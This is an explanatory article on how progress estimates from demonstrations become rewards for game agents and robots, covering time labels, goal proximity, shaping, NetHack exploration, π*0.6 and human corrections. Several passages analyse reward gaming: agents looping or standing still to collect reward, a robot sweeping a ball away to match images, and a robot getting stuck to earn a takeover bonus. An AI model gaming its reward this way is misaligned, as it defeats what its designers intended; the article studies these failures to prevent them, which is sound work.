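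The trained models were built from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using 35,000 pairs of trajectories per game. Each pair had a preferred and a rejected trajectory, and training pushed the model to score the preferred one higher rather than to predict t/T itself.

These models worked well on the game they had trained on, except for BlocksWorld, and badly on the other games. Of the 20 combinations of a training game and a different test game, 16 did worse than counting steps. The model trained on WebShop scored about 0.71 on three of the other four games, which is what predictions unrelated to the labels would get. So even when training on ordered progress works within one game, the model may learn little about progress in general.

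Shen and colleagues report that error increases by an average of 138% on new games. The average error rises from 0.287 to 0.600, an increase of 109%, while averaging the five models' percentage increases gives 132%. They don't say how they calculated 138%, but the increase is large by any of these measures.

The language-model judge needed no training on the benchmark. Shen and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the task and the full history, and asked it for a progress score from 0 to 100. The model had the lowest error of any method on BlocksWorld and TextWorld. Shen and colleagues suggest that TextWorld's tasks suit the model because those tasks resemble checklists.

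### How StateFactory estimates progress

StateFactory also uses gpt-oss-20b, but doesn't use it to produce a score. After each command, the model updates a list of relevant objects and their attributes, such as location or temperature. It also writes the goal in the same form. For the potato task, the goal would be one object, a potato, with the attributes "hot" and "on the dining table".

A second, much smaller model turns words into vectors, so that StateFactory can measure how similar two descriptions are. For each object in the goal, it looks for the best match in the current list:

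match = (similarity of the objects' names) × (average similarity of their attributes).

Predicted progress is the average match over all the objects in the goal. In an invented example, a cold potato on the countertop has a similarity of 0.2 to "hot" and 0.4 to "on the dining table", which average 0.3. Its name similarity is 1, so its match is 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. Heating it raises the first similarity to 1 and the match to 0.7, and then putting it on the table raises the match to 1. Multiplying by the name similarity prevents a hot mug on the table from counting as a hot potato.

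These estimates depend on the situation, not on elapsed time. In a run where the agent has to look at a CD under a desk lamp, finding the CD added 0.29 to the estimate, finding the lamp added 0.02 and switching it on added 0.22. Time labels would have given all three the same credit. However, the method's instructions forbid adding intermediate steps to the goal, so a step that time labels would credit, such as opening a door or fetching a key, may earn little until it changes something the goal mentions.

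Much of the benefit comes from how StateFactory organises the information. When Shen and colleagues compared the goal with the game's raw text, the error was 0.57, slightly worse than the step counter's. Filtering the text for relevant sentences reduced the error to 0.43, grouping those sentences by object reduced it to 0.35, and separating the attributes reduced it to 0.30.

StateFactory's advantage over a judge also depends on the language model. With gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, StateFactory scored 0.36 and the judge 0.324. With Qwen3-14B, StateFactory's error was 0.58, and the judge's was 0.349 with reasoning and 0.424 without. A weaker model may make mistakes in the list that it would avoid if simply asked how the task was going.

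### Better planning is not evidence for time labels

Shen and colleagues also used StateFactory to help an agent choose commands. They built on ReAct, in which a language model writes a short thought before each command. In the enhanced version, the model first shortlists three commands, or five in ScienceWorld. StateFactory estimates the state each command would lead to and scores the change in progress, minus a penalty for repetition. The model receives these scores before choosing a command.

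| Game | ReAct success rate | With StateFactory |
|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 34.33% | 55.97% |
| ScienceWorld | 22.63% | 35.03% |
| BlocksWorld | 85.00% | 93.00% |

The gains are substantial, but the enhanced agent also had a shortlist, lookahead and a penalty for repeating itself. Shen and colleagues don't report a version with these additions but without StateFactory's progress scores, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the scores.

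None of this shows that t/T labels help an agent. StateFactory was not trained on the benchmark's labels, which were used only to measure its accuracy. A step counter could not have replaced StateFactory in the planner, because every command on the shortlist advances the clock by one step and would receive the same gain of 1/T. The agent would have no reason to prefer heating the potato to opening an empty drawer. A reward model trained on time labels could rank the commands, because it predicts progress from what the agent observes, but the planning experiments did not include one.

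## Goal-proximity imitation: turning progress labels into a reward for an agent

No agent in the RewardPrediction study learned from a reward model trained on elapsed time. Lee, Szot and colleagues had already trained agents on a similar reward in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity* (2021). Their agents had recordings of the states an expert passed through, but not the expert's actions, and received no success signal from the environment. A neural network learned to predict how close each state was to the goal, and the agent's only reward was the change in that prediction.

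### A label that counts the remaining steps

Lee and colleagues call the predicted quantity *goal proximity*. Step t of a demonstration with T steps gets the label

δ^(T − t),

where δ = 0.95. The last step therefore gets 1, the one before it 0.95, and the one before that about 0.90. This differs from t/T, as the two mug demonstrations show.

| Event | t/T, five steps | t/T, ten steps | Proximity, five steps | Proximity, ten steps |
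|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks up the mug | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| drops it | | 0.60 | | 0.81 |
| picks it up again | | 0.70 | | 0.86 |
| walks to the cupboard | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| opens the cupboard | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| puts the mug inside | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Once the expert is holding the mug for the last time, the proximity labels are the same in both demonstrations, because each has three steps left. Time wasted earlier no longer affects these labels. But dropping the mug still raises the label, because it brings the end of the recording one step closer.

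Lee and colleagues write that slow and fast demonstrations give the same progress, because progress is a relative position within a trajectory. That is true of t/T but not of their own label. If one expert takes ten steps and another does the same things at half the speed, the halfway point gets a label of 0.77 in the first recording and 0.60 in the second.

If a task gives a reward of 1 on completion and the discount factor is 0.95, the exponential label δ^(T − t) is, apart from a constant factor, the discounted reward that the expert went on to receive. Averaging these labels, as the model does, therefore gives the value of a state under the expert's policy, at least for states in the demonstrations. The average of t/T has no such meaning. However, the exponential label gives a weak signal far from the goal. The last step of a demonstration raises the label by 0.05, while a step taken 50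 steps from the end raises it by 0.004. Lee and colleagues also tried a label that falls by a fixed amount for each remaining step, and it did about as well or slightly worse.

### Learning from the agent's own attempts

To correct the model's predictions for states that no expert visited, Lee and colleagues kept training it while the agent learned, and labelled every state the agent visited 0. The model minimises

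E_expert[(f(s) − δ^(T − t))²] + E_agent[f(s)²],

where f(s) is its prediction for state s. If the expert and the agent visit a state equally often, the best prediction is half the expert's label. If the agent visits it three times as often, the best prediction is a quarter of the label. An agent that lingers in an overrated state therefore adds zeros for that state, and the prediction falls at the next update. On a task in which a robot arm picks up a block, the agent failed without these updates.

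In goal-proximity imitation, the negative examples improve along with the agent, unlike the random failures in RewardPrediction, which stay equally easy to recognise however long a model trains on them. The negative examples eventually include the agent's successes, because the system cannot distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest stopping training early or lowering the learning rate.

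The full reward for moving from s to s′ is

f(s′) − f(s) − λU(s′).

The last term penalizes uncertainty. Five networks each predict a state's proximity to the goal. Their average prediction is f, their standard deviation is U, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The networks tend to disagree about states unlike those in the demonstrations, so the penalty discourages the agent from seeking states where a high prediction may be an error.

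### Results on six tasks

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents could handle situations that the demonstrations did not cover. In two maze tasks, the demonstrations used only some of the possible starting points and goals. In the other four tasks, the agent's starting conditions varied more than the expert's.

The experiments compare goal-proximity imitation with several other methods. Behavioural cloning copies the expert's actions, and BCO does the same after guessing the actions missing from the demonstrations. GAIL trains a network, called a discriminator, to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and rewards the agent when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the expert's. GAIfO and GAIfO-s are versions of GAIL that need only observations.

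| Task | Success with goal proximity | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing four rooms, with 25% of positions covered | nearly 100% | behavioural cloning about 60%, BCO 35%, GAIL 30% |
| Picking up a block | about 80% | behavioural cloning, the next best, about 40% |
| Pushing a block | over 90% | higher than every other method |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a flag | 35% | BCO 1%, GAIfO 2%, GAIfO-s 7%; methods given the expert's actions did better |
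| Steering through a continuous maze | higher than behavioural cloning | a method with access to the task reward did best |
| Rotating a block in a robot hand | poor | GAIfO-s did well |

These are strong results for a method that is given neither actions nor rewards. They also support using a graded label. GAIfO-s has a similar network, but it learns only to separate expert states from agent states. Across four tasks, predicting proximity and rewarding its change improved average success by 66.7% over GAIfO-s, while rewarding the level of proximity improved it by only 25.8%. The uncertainty penalty raised these figures to 68.7% and 26.4%, a small gain for a component that Lee and colleagues describe as especially important.

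The form of the reward mattered a lot in the robot hand task, where the agent can end an episode early only by succeeding. GAIfO-s gives mostly negative rewards, so its agent has a reason to finish quickly. The difference reward lacks this incentive, and subtracting 0.005 at every step did not help. Lee and colleagues then kept their proximity model but changed the reward to log f − log(1 − f), which is negative whenever f is below 0.5. With this reward, their method did better than both GAIfO-s and GAIL. On the walking task, the level reward beat the difference reward, which they attribute to a bias towards surviving longer.

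### What each form of reward pays for

The same progress estimate can thus lead to different behaviour. Suppose an agent is one step from finishing, the model correctly estimates its progress at 0.9, and the discount factor is 0.99. The agent can finish now, stand still forever, or keep undoing and redoing part of the task, with its progress falling to 0.7 and returning to 0.9 each time. The episode ends when the task is complete. The table gives the total discounted reward for each choice.

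| Reward | Finish now | Stand still forever | Undo and redo forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.00 | 90.00 | 79.95 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Difference, with losses set to zero | 0.10 | 0.00 | 9.95 |
| Shaping alone | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Shaping plus 1 for success | 0.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The level reward makes finishing a bad choice, as it did with the hot potato. Standing still forever at progress 0.9 is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.99) = 90, while finishing is worth only 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, finishing now beats waiting forever only if progress is below 0.01. The problem also arises in episodes that end, since an agent that waits one step and then finishes gets 0.9 + 0.99 = 1.89.

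Letting the episode continue after success removes the problem, since the finished state is then worth 100. Another solution is to subtract 1 from every reward. Standing still at 0.9 then earns -0.1 per step, or -10 in total, while finishing earns 0. But negative rewards make any ending attractive, including a bad one. An agent stuck at 0.1 would receive -0.9 per step, so if the episode also ended when the robot fell over, falling over would be its best option.

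The difference reward avoids both problems. Without discounting, the gains add up to

(p_1 − p_0) + (p_2 − p_1) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}) = p_T − p_0,

so only the starting and final progress count. A loop from 0.5 to 0.3 and back costs 0.2 and then earns 0.2. Standing still earns nothing, and discounting gives the agent a mild reason to hurry.

The weakness of the difference reward is that an agent that goes from 0 to 0.9 and gets stuck still receives nine tenths of the reward for completing the task. With discounting, the agent may even prefer getting stuck to finishing. Jumping from 0 to 0.9 in one step earns 0.9 immediately, whereas finishing the task in 50 equal steps earns about 0.79. So when this reward replaces the task's own, a model that overestimates progress at one easily reached state can lead the agent away from the goal.

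Someone might set negative rewards to zero to avoid punishing an agent for noisy predictions, but this would again let the agent gain reward by looping. Each trip from 0.5 to 0.3 and back would earn 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth 9.95, while completing the task from 0.5 is worth at most 0.5. In the mug game, the agent could collect 0.13 again and again by dropping the mug and picking it up. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles had a reward of this kind.

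Shaping has the opposite limitation, because with a final potential of zero its terms add up to the same discounted total whatever the agent does. In the table, finishing gives 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 at once. Standing still gives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009 at every step, and the discounted sum of those steps is also −0.9. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policies are optimal under an existing task reward, but it can't supply a task reward. Lee and colleagues studied a setting where the environment gives no reward, so correctly applied shaping would leave the agent with nothing to learn.

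Leaving the final potential at its predicted value changes this. The total becomes

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0),

and the first term is in effect a reward for the last state. If the model predicts 1 for a finished task and 0 for every other ending, the agent receives an ordinary success reward. If it predicts 0.9 for a failure, the agent receives 0.9 for failing.

Many learning methods keep a Q-value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose Q-values start at the potential. So using a good progress estimate as the potential gives the agent better first guesses, which later experience of the task reward can correct.

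### When waiting raises the estimate

In the cases so far, predicted progress stays the same while the agent stands still. But a model that can detect elapsed time may raise its prediction while nothing happens. Suppose it has learned that demonstrations last about 50 steps and adds 0.02 per step. A difference reward then gives the agent 0.02 per step whether it waits, works or undoes earlier work, so it can collect the whole reward by waiting for 50 steps. Most real models would combine elapsed time with other evidence, so the agent would get some reward for waiting and more for useful work.

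The danger is smaller if the estimate serves only as a potential added to a task reward. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward becomes

γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent reached the old state and t′ the time at which it reached the new one. The potentials still cancel, leaving the task's own return minus Φ(s_0, t_0), so the best policies do not change. A potential that only tracks the clock would be harmless but useless, because it would add the same amount whichever action the agent chose.

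The result also covers models that are still learning, as long as the number subtracted at each step is the one added at the previous step. Updating the model mid-episode and then recomputing the old state's potential would mean the two numbers no longer cancel. Scoring a whole episode with one fixed version of the model avoids this.

Devlin and Kudenko tested the theorem with deliberately bad potentials. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, losing 1 point per step and gaining 100 at the goal. In one version, each state received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the potentials were random but tended to be higher further from the goal, which drew the agent away from it. The agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, though more slowly than an agent without shaping. This contradicted an earlier view that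 a shaping reward has to converge before an agent can.

The proof for potential-based shaping sums rewards over an infinite sequence and does not cover the potential in the final state. If the potential is a progress estimate that rises with the clock and reaches 1 when an episode stops after 50 steps, the agent is rewarded for waiting unless the final potential is set to zero. The proof also requires the shaping term to use the same discount factor as the agent.

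### Progress as a guide to exploration in NetHack

A learned progress reward does not have to define the whole task. *Learning About Progress From Experts* (Bruce, Anand et al., 2023) uses one to help an agent explore NetHack, a game in which a hero descends through a randomly generated dungeon. A full game can take an experienced player more than 24 hours and 30,000 actions. The agent chooses from 121 actions at each step, so it seldom finds a distant reward by chance.

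The demonstrations came from ten of the best players on a public server. They comprised 16,478 sessions and about 184 million steps, without recorded actions. The model looked at two screens from the same game and predicted how many steps apart they were, with a negative number if the second came first. Because the gaps ranged up to 10,000 steps, it learned them on a logarithmic scale:

y = sgn(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|),

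where i and j are the positions of the two screens. This label avoids having to say what fraction of a game is complete, which would mean little when games differ so much in length.

At each step, the agent received the task's own reward plus 0.01 times the predicted gap between the current screen and the one eight steps earlier. An agent that progressed at the experts' pace would have a predicted gap of about eight and so receive a bonus of about 0.08 per step. With the study's discount factor of 0.997, that bonus would total about 27 if it continued forever. The harder tasks gave a reward of 1,000 for success, so finishing was still worth much more than collecting bonuses, unless success was more than about 1,200 steps away. The agents raised predicted progress faster than the experts had, and they played more recklessly, so the actual bonus could be larger.

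Bruce and colleagues tested seven tasks, training each agent for a billion steps. On four of them, no competing method earned any reward. The hardest was to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. An intermediate human player managed this in 48% of 170 games. With the progress bonus, the agent also found the Oracle, in about 550 steps on average. On tasks with frequent rewards, such as raising the game score, the bonus did about as well as the other methods.

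Using the eight-step progress estimate itself as the bonus worked better than using its change from one step to the next. Measuring progress from the first screen of the game worked worse still, because many different paths can connect two distant screens and the estimates were very noisy. If the estimates were exact differences of a single progress function, the bonuses from going in a loop would still cancel in the long run. Training on pairs in both orders encourages this consistency but does not guarantee it, so an agent could gain a net bonus from some loops.

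The NetHack screen can display a turn counter. When the counter was visible, the model predicted the gaps much more accurately, but it relied almost entirely on the counter. An agent trained with this model explored poorly, since even random actions advance the counter. Bruce and colleagues therefore hid it in their main experiments. Accuracy on the time labels is a poor way to choose between models, because the model with the lower prediction error produced a worse reward.

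They add that removing a clock may be harder in other settings, where signs of passing time are less obvious. They also doubt that the method suits tasks that repeat a cycle or maintain a state, such as balancing a pole, because a later moment in these tasks is no closer to completion.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows that demonstrations can be useful even when most of their moves are random. On a grid of 200 by 200 squares, the demonstrator moved at random 97.5% of the time and took the best step otherwise. Random moves in opposite directions cancel out over many recordings, so the model still learned that moving towards the goal was progress. An agent using the model found more direct routes than those in the demonstrations. This depends on the random moves having no preferred direction, because averaging does not remove a detour that every expert makes.

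### When later rewards get in the way of earlier steps

Dense rewards can cause trouble even when each one looks reasonable. In *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. They matched the agent's camera images to those in a demonstration and gave higher rewards for closer matches, instead of using time labels.

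When the agent had to imitate only the first part of the demonstration, it quickly learned to grasp the ball. Given the whole demonstration, it swept the ball out of view and moved its empty gripper to the basket. This matched most of the later images in the demonstration, because the gripper followed the expert's path. The agent sometimes lifted the ball while exploring, but it usually dropped the ball or failed to carry it to the basket, so it matched the later images badly. It learned that lifting the ball led to less reward than pushing it away.

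A reward model trained on time labels could have the same problem. The gripper is near the basket late in every successful demonstration, so a model that relies more on the gripper than on the ball would give an empty gripper at the basket a high score. The agent would then receive a positive difference reward for moving there without the ball. Hand-designed rewards usually avoid this by rewarding movement towards the basket only while the robot holds the ball.

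Liu, Dong and colleagues propose to make the agent short-sighted at first. Their method starts with a low discount factor, so that later rewards count for little, and raises it as the agent masters more of the demonstration. Once the agent can follow the first k steps, the discount factor becomes

γ = 0.2^(1/k).

A reward k steps ahead has a weight of 0.2, so the discount factor is about 0.85 after 10 mastered steps and about 0.97 after 50.

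To estimate k, the method finds the most similar demonstration image for each image the agent sees. If the agent is following the expert, the positions of these matches should mostly increase. For the sequence 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7, the longest increasing subsequence has five entries, such as 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The method raises k by one when the agent's longest increasing subsequence is at least 90% as long as the shortest one found by comparing pairs of demonstrations. As with time labels, later images should match later positions, but the method uses this order only to control the discount factor. When Liu, Dong and colleagues used the subsequence's length as the reward itself, the agent performed poorly.

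In tests on nine robot tasks with ten demonstrations each, the method had the highest final success rate on seven and learned faster on eight. The largest gains were on tasks such as basketball, where a later step makes sense only after an earlier one. The abstract claims a significant improvement on all nine tasks, which these counts don't support. Fixed discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99 did worse, as did schedules that raised the factor at a preset rate. Showing the agent only the start of the demonstration and gradually adding the rest also helped, but less, because the agent received no guidance about later steps whenever the schedule fell behind.

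A low discount factor works only if the agent can get rewards soon. With a discount factor of 0.85, a success reward 100 steps away has a weight of about one ten-millionth, so an agent with a sparse reward would have almost nothing to learn from. A low discount factor also doesn't correct a bad estimate. It gives the agent time to learn the grasp before the rewards near the basket begin to matter, but an empty gripper at the basket still scores as highly as before.

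## A robot policy trained on time remaining: π*0.6

In goal-proximity imitation, the agent never learned whether an attempt had succeeded. In _π*0.6_, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on both elapsed time and outcome. Their vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. It folds laundry, assembles cardboard boxes and makes espresso.

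People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward follows from that mark and the attempt's length T:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| every step before the last | −1 |
| last step of a success | 0 |
| last step of a failure | −C_fail, a large penalty |

A second network, the value function, learns to predict the sum of the remaining rewards. The policy then learns from all the recorded actions, each labeled with whether it turned out better than the value function predicted.

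### When remaining time is a value

Suppose that every attempt succeeds. At step t the demonstrator has T − t steps left, each costing 1, so the return from there is −(T − t). The value of a state s is the average of these returns over all the times the demonstrator passes through it:

V(s) = −E[T − t | s].

Averaging the number of remaining steps therefore gives the exact undiscounted value of a state under the demonstrator's policy. A network trained to predict the count with squared error learns this average. Amin and colleagues' network instead predicts probabilities for 201 bins and takes the expected value.

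The time label contains the same count, but divides it by the length of the recording it came from:

t/T = 1 − (T − t)/T.

If all recordings have the same length, the two labels differ only in scale and rank states identically. If the lengths differ, the labels can rank them differently. Suppose one demonstration starts with a flat shirt and takes 10 steps to fold it, and another starts with a crumpled shirt and takes 90 steps to flatten it, then 10 to fold it.

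| State | Where it occurs | Steps left | t/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| flat shirt | start of the short recording | 10 | 0.00 |
| flat shirt | step 90 of the long recording | 10 | 0.90 |
| half-flattened shirt | step 50 of the long recording | 50 | 0.50 |

A model trained on t/T gives the flat shirt 0.45, the average of 0.00 and 0.90, and so ranks it below the half-flattened shirt. Time remaining gives the flat shirt a value of −10 and the half-flattened shirt −50, which is the right order. Amin and colleagues also scale their values to between −1 and 0, but they divide by the maximum episode length for the task. This divisor is the same for every recording of a task, so scaling doesn't change the ranking.

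As with the dropped mug, counting remaining steps still gives credit for setbacks. Researchers working on cloth folding have corrected such labels directly.

Both labels also reflect the demonstrators' behavior rather than the best possible policy. Suppose a robot could reach a shelf in 2 steps through a gap, but every demonstrator goes around the table in 12. The value of the robot's current state is −12 under the demonstrators' policy and −2 under the best one. The time label also reflects the 12-step route, because nobody recorded the route through the gap. In π*0.6, the first value function reflects the behavior of human demonstrators, and later ones reflect a mixture of that behavior and the behavior of the robot's earlier policies.

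### What failures change

When some attempts fail, remaining time is no longer enough to judge a state. Suppose a robot is carrying a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, to an espresso machine. In state A, it is 5 steps from success but has a poor grip, and half of its attempts fail. In state B, it is 10 steps from success with a firm grip, and 5% of its attempts fail.

Labels from successful attempts alone put A ahead, at −5 against −10. The dropped portafilters never enter the average, because those recordings didn't end in success. If a failure costs 50 in total, the values are

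V(A) = 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−50) = −27.5

V(B) = 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−50) = −12.

B is now much better. A is better only when the failure penalty is below about 15.6 steps, where its shorter route outweighs its higher risk of failure. With a penalty of 1,000, A's value is −502.5 and B's is −59.5, and nearly all of the difference comes from the chance of failure. A large penalty, like the one Amin and colleagues use, therefore makes the value mostly a prediction of success, with speed separating states that are about equally safe.

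Time labels can also reflect failures if the data include failed attempts. In 20-step demonstrations, A would be labeled 0.75 and B 0.50. If every step of a failed attempt is labeled 0, the average label becomes 0.375 for A and 0.475 for B, so B is again ahead. But this requires failed attempts that pass through A and B, which most of the random failures in RewardPrediction do not.

Learning about failures takes human work that plain time labels don't require. For π*0.6, raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, such as how well the robot folded a garment, and the researchers combined these judgments into a single rating.

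### Choosing actions by their advantage

The value function scores situations, but the policy has to learn which actions to take. Amin and colleagues estimate the advantage of an action by looking 50 steps ahead in the same recording:

advantage = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

If the attempt doesn't end within the 50 steps, the rewards add up to −50. The advantage is therefore zero when the predicted number of remaining steps falls by 50 over that period. The table shows invented cases in which the value function predicts 400 remaining steps at the start.

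| Over the next 50 steps, the robot | Predicted steps left | Difference reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| works faster than usual | 330 | +70 | +20 |
| works at the usual pace | 350 | +50 | 0 |
| works slowly | 370 | +30 | −20 |
| stands still | 400 | 0 | −50 |
| undoes some of its work | 430 | −30 | −80 |

Unlike a difference reward, which is positive for any forward movement, the advantage is positive only when movement is faster than the average in the data. Standing still therefore has a clearly negative advantage, whereas its difference reward is zero.

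These numbers are informative only because the value function averages over many attempts. If it memorised how many steps were left in each successful recording, its prediction would fall by exactly 50 every 50 steps, and every advantage would be zero. In one laundry recording, the robot's left arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had already folded. The value function had learned from other attempts that a crumpled shirt takes longer to finish, so it gave that stretch a negative advantage even though the attempt succeeded.

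The researchers use *advantage conditioning*, which turns each advantage into a text label. During training, the policy receives "Advantage: positive" as an extra input if the advantage is above a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The policy learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels. When the robot is working, the label is always "Advantage: positive".

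Bayes' rule shows why it improves the policy. Suppose that in a certain situation, the recorded robot grasped a shirt's collar 60% of the time and its sleeve 40% of the time. The collar grasps were positive in 20% of cases and the sleeve grasps in 70%. Then

P(positive) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.40

P(sleeve | positive) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70.

Asking for a positive action raises the share of sleeve grasps from 40% to 70%. Comparing the policy's predictions with and without the label can strengthen this preference further. To allow this, the researchers omit the label 30% of the time during training. They mostly avoid strengthening the preference too much because that can lead to overly aggressive motions.

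In this example, an action that never occurs in the recordings still has a probability of zero after conditioning. Advantage conditioning can select better past behaviour, but new behaviour must come from elsewhere. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on randomness in the policy and on human intervention to produce it.

A "positive" action is one of the better ones in the data, whether or not its estimated advantage is above zero. During the initial training on human demonstrations, the researchers set the threshold so that about 30% of the data counts as positive. In later rounds, they generally set it so that about 40% of the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they use only 10%, because the policy already succeeded often but worked slowly.

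### What the robot learned to do

The first stage used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations across many tasks and robot types. For each test task, the researchers then trained the policy on demonstrations of that task, let the robot practise, and retrained both networks on the results. In some attempts, a person could take control and correct the robot.

| Task | Time limit | Result after practice |
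|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts | 200 seconds | 50% more successes per hour after two rounds |
| Fold varied laundry, measured on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | more than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | more than twice as many successes per hour; about half as many failures |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | successes per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second |
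| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 seconds | 97% success after two rounds |

The baseline is the policy before practice. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

These are strong results on difficult physical tasks, but they come from a whole training system, of which the reward is only one part. Measuring successes per hour also favours a reward that penalises every step, because both depend on speed. The clearest evidence for the reward comes from T-shirts and shorts, where the robot improved over two rounds of 300 attempts without any human corrections. Amin and colleagues say the collar task also used no corrections, but the appendix to their 2025 paper lists 658 correction episodes in the data for that task.

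The policy's performance depends heavily on how it uses the value function. On the T-shirts and shorts task, the researchers used the same robot data to try two standard alternatives to advantage conditioning. One gives more weight to actions with a higher advantage, and the other, PPO, directly raises or lowers the probability of actions. Neither did much better than the policy from before practice. The conference version by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) adds a test in which the policy learned only from demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts. That policy also did worse than the full method.

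Neither version tests a value function trained on t/T or one trained only on successes, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from counting remaining steps and how much from penalising failures.

### Corrections that move the task backwards

Amin and colleagues make one exception to the advantage rule. They label every action a person takes after taking control of the robot as positive, whatever the value function predicts. They consider this reasonable if experts always provide good corrections, but they note that even expert operators can't guarantee this, and that taking over is itself disruptive.

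*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) measured how good such corrections are. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and took over when they thought it was failing or making too little progress. For each task, the researchers separately trained a strong reference policy and a value function to judge what people did.

Their tasks give a reward only at success, with a discount factor γ. A state d steps from the goal under the best policy therefore has a value of about γ^d, and taking a logarithm recovers d. For a takeover lasting k steps, they define

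progress = (steps to the goal before − steps to the goal after) / k.

A takeover that lasts 20 steps and reduces the distance from 50 to 40 scores 0.5. If the distance instead rises to 54, the takeover scores −0.2. Taking the best possible action at every step scores 1. Remaining-time labels would give both takeovers a score of 1, since 20 steps of the recording pass either way.

In the study, 30.1% of takeovers had negative progress and 83.0% scored below 1. Teegavarapu and colleagues also compared actions by how long the task would take after each one, relative to the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for ordinary human demonstrations. Even a complete demonstration may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly someone could finish a task.

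If the value function is accurate, a necessary retreat should not count as negative progress. For example, pulling out a jammed peg brings the robot closer to success because it can't insert the peg otherwise. But the value function may be less accurate in the awkward states where people take over. It may also undervalue a workable strategy that the reference policy doesn't use, such as grasping an object from the other side. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the trained policies often preferred different solutions.

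Their data also contain evidence in favour of corrections. The value function rated the person's action higher than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so people improved on what the robot was about to do more often than not, though only just at the lower end of that range. The participants controlled a simulated arm through a limited interface, so these percentages may not apply to Physical Intelligence's expert operators. The results still cast doubt on the assumption that every correction deserves a positive label.

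*Q-OIL* treats human corrections as hints about where to explore. The robot receives a small bonus for each step under human control, in addition to the task reward. With an ordinary value function, this could teach the robot to get stuck so that a person takes over and it collects the bonus. *Q-OIL* therefore trains two value functions. The first learns only from the task reward. The second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first function's estimate for everything afterwards, so the bonus doesn't raise the value of the mistakes that led to the takeover. The bonus matters less as the robot improves and people intervene less.

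On a real two-armed robot, this method put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 trials, while a method combining imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning never did. On a task that involved pouring coffee beans, this method succeeded in 70% of trials and the other in 30%, but each had only 10 trials. This method also needed less human control during training on both tasks.

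### Finding a shorter path than the demonstrator's

A demonstrator's timing can still help a robot outperform the demonstrator. In *When a Robot Is More Capable Than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the demonstrators knew what to do but had limited controls. For one group of demonstrations, they used a joystick that moved a robot arm along one axis at a time, although the arm could move along several at once.

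Li and colleagues start from goal-proximity imitation, which labels expert states with δ^(T − t) and rewards the agent for the change in predicted proximity. This reward depends on the states the agent reaches, not on how the expert moved between them. An agent that gets from a state with 30 steps left to one with 6 left receives the same total reward whether it takes 24 steps or 8, until discounting is applied, which makes the faster route earn more.

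The difficulty is that goal-proximity imitation labels all of the agent's own states 0. A shortcut through states that no expert visited therefore looks like a move away from the goal. Li and colleagues keep the zeros for most unfamiliar states, but make an exception when the agent leaves familiar territory and later returns to it. They then interpolate between the two ends:

target = δ^(d_start + (j/k)(d_end − d_start)).

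Here d_start and d_end are the predicted numbers of steps left at the two ends of a stretch, k is the stretch's length, and j is the agent's position in it. If an 8-step shortcut takes the agent from 30 steps left to 6, the halfway point counts as 18 steps left. With δ = 0.95, the target there is about 0.40 instead of 0.

This is linear interpolation, but unlike with t/T, the researchers apply it to the agent's attempts instead of the expert's recordings, and they interpolate the number of remaining steps before converting it to a proximity. To decide which states are familiar, they run the network several times with random parts switched off. If its predictions for a state vary no more than they do for expert states, that state can serve as an end point. Early in training they still set most interpolated targets to 0, since the network's predictions are not yet reliable.

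In a simple grid, the expert could move only horizontally and vertically, and always followed the top row, then the right-hand column. The agent could also move diagonally, but only the method with interpolation found the diagonal route. On a real robot arm, the same method picked up and placed an object in 12 seconds, while a policy that copied the joystick demonstrations took 100 seconds. The paper describes this as ten times faster, though the ratio is about eight.

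Much of the improvement can come without interpolation. In a maze where the expert could use only a tenth of the available acceleration, the full method took 100 steps on average and ordinary goal-proximity imitation took 113. Both could accelerate harder than the expert, so interpolation accounts for only the 13-step difference between them.

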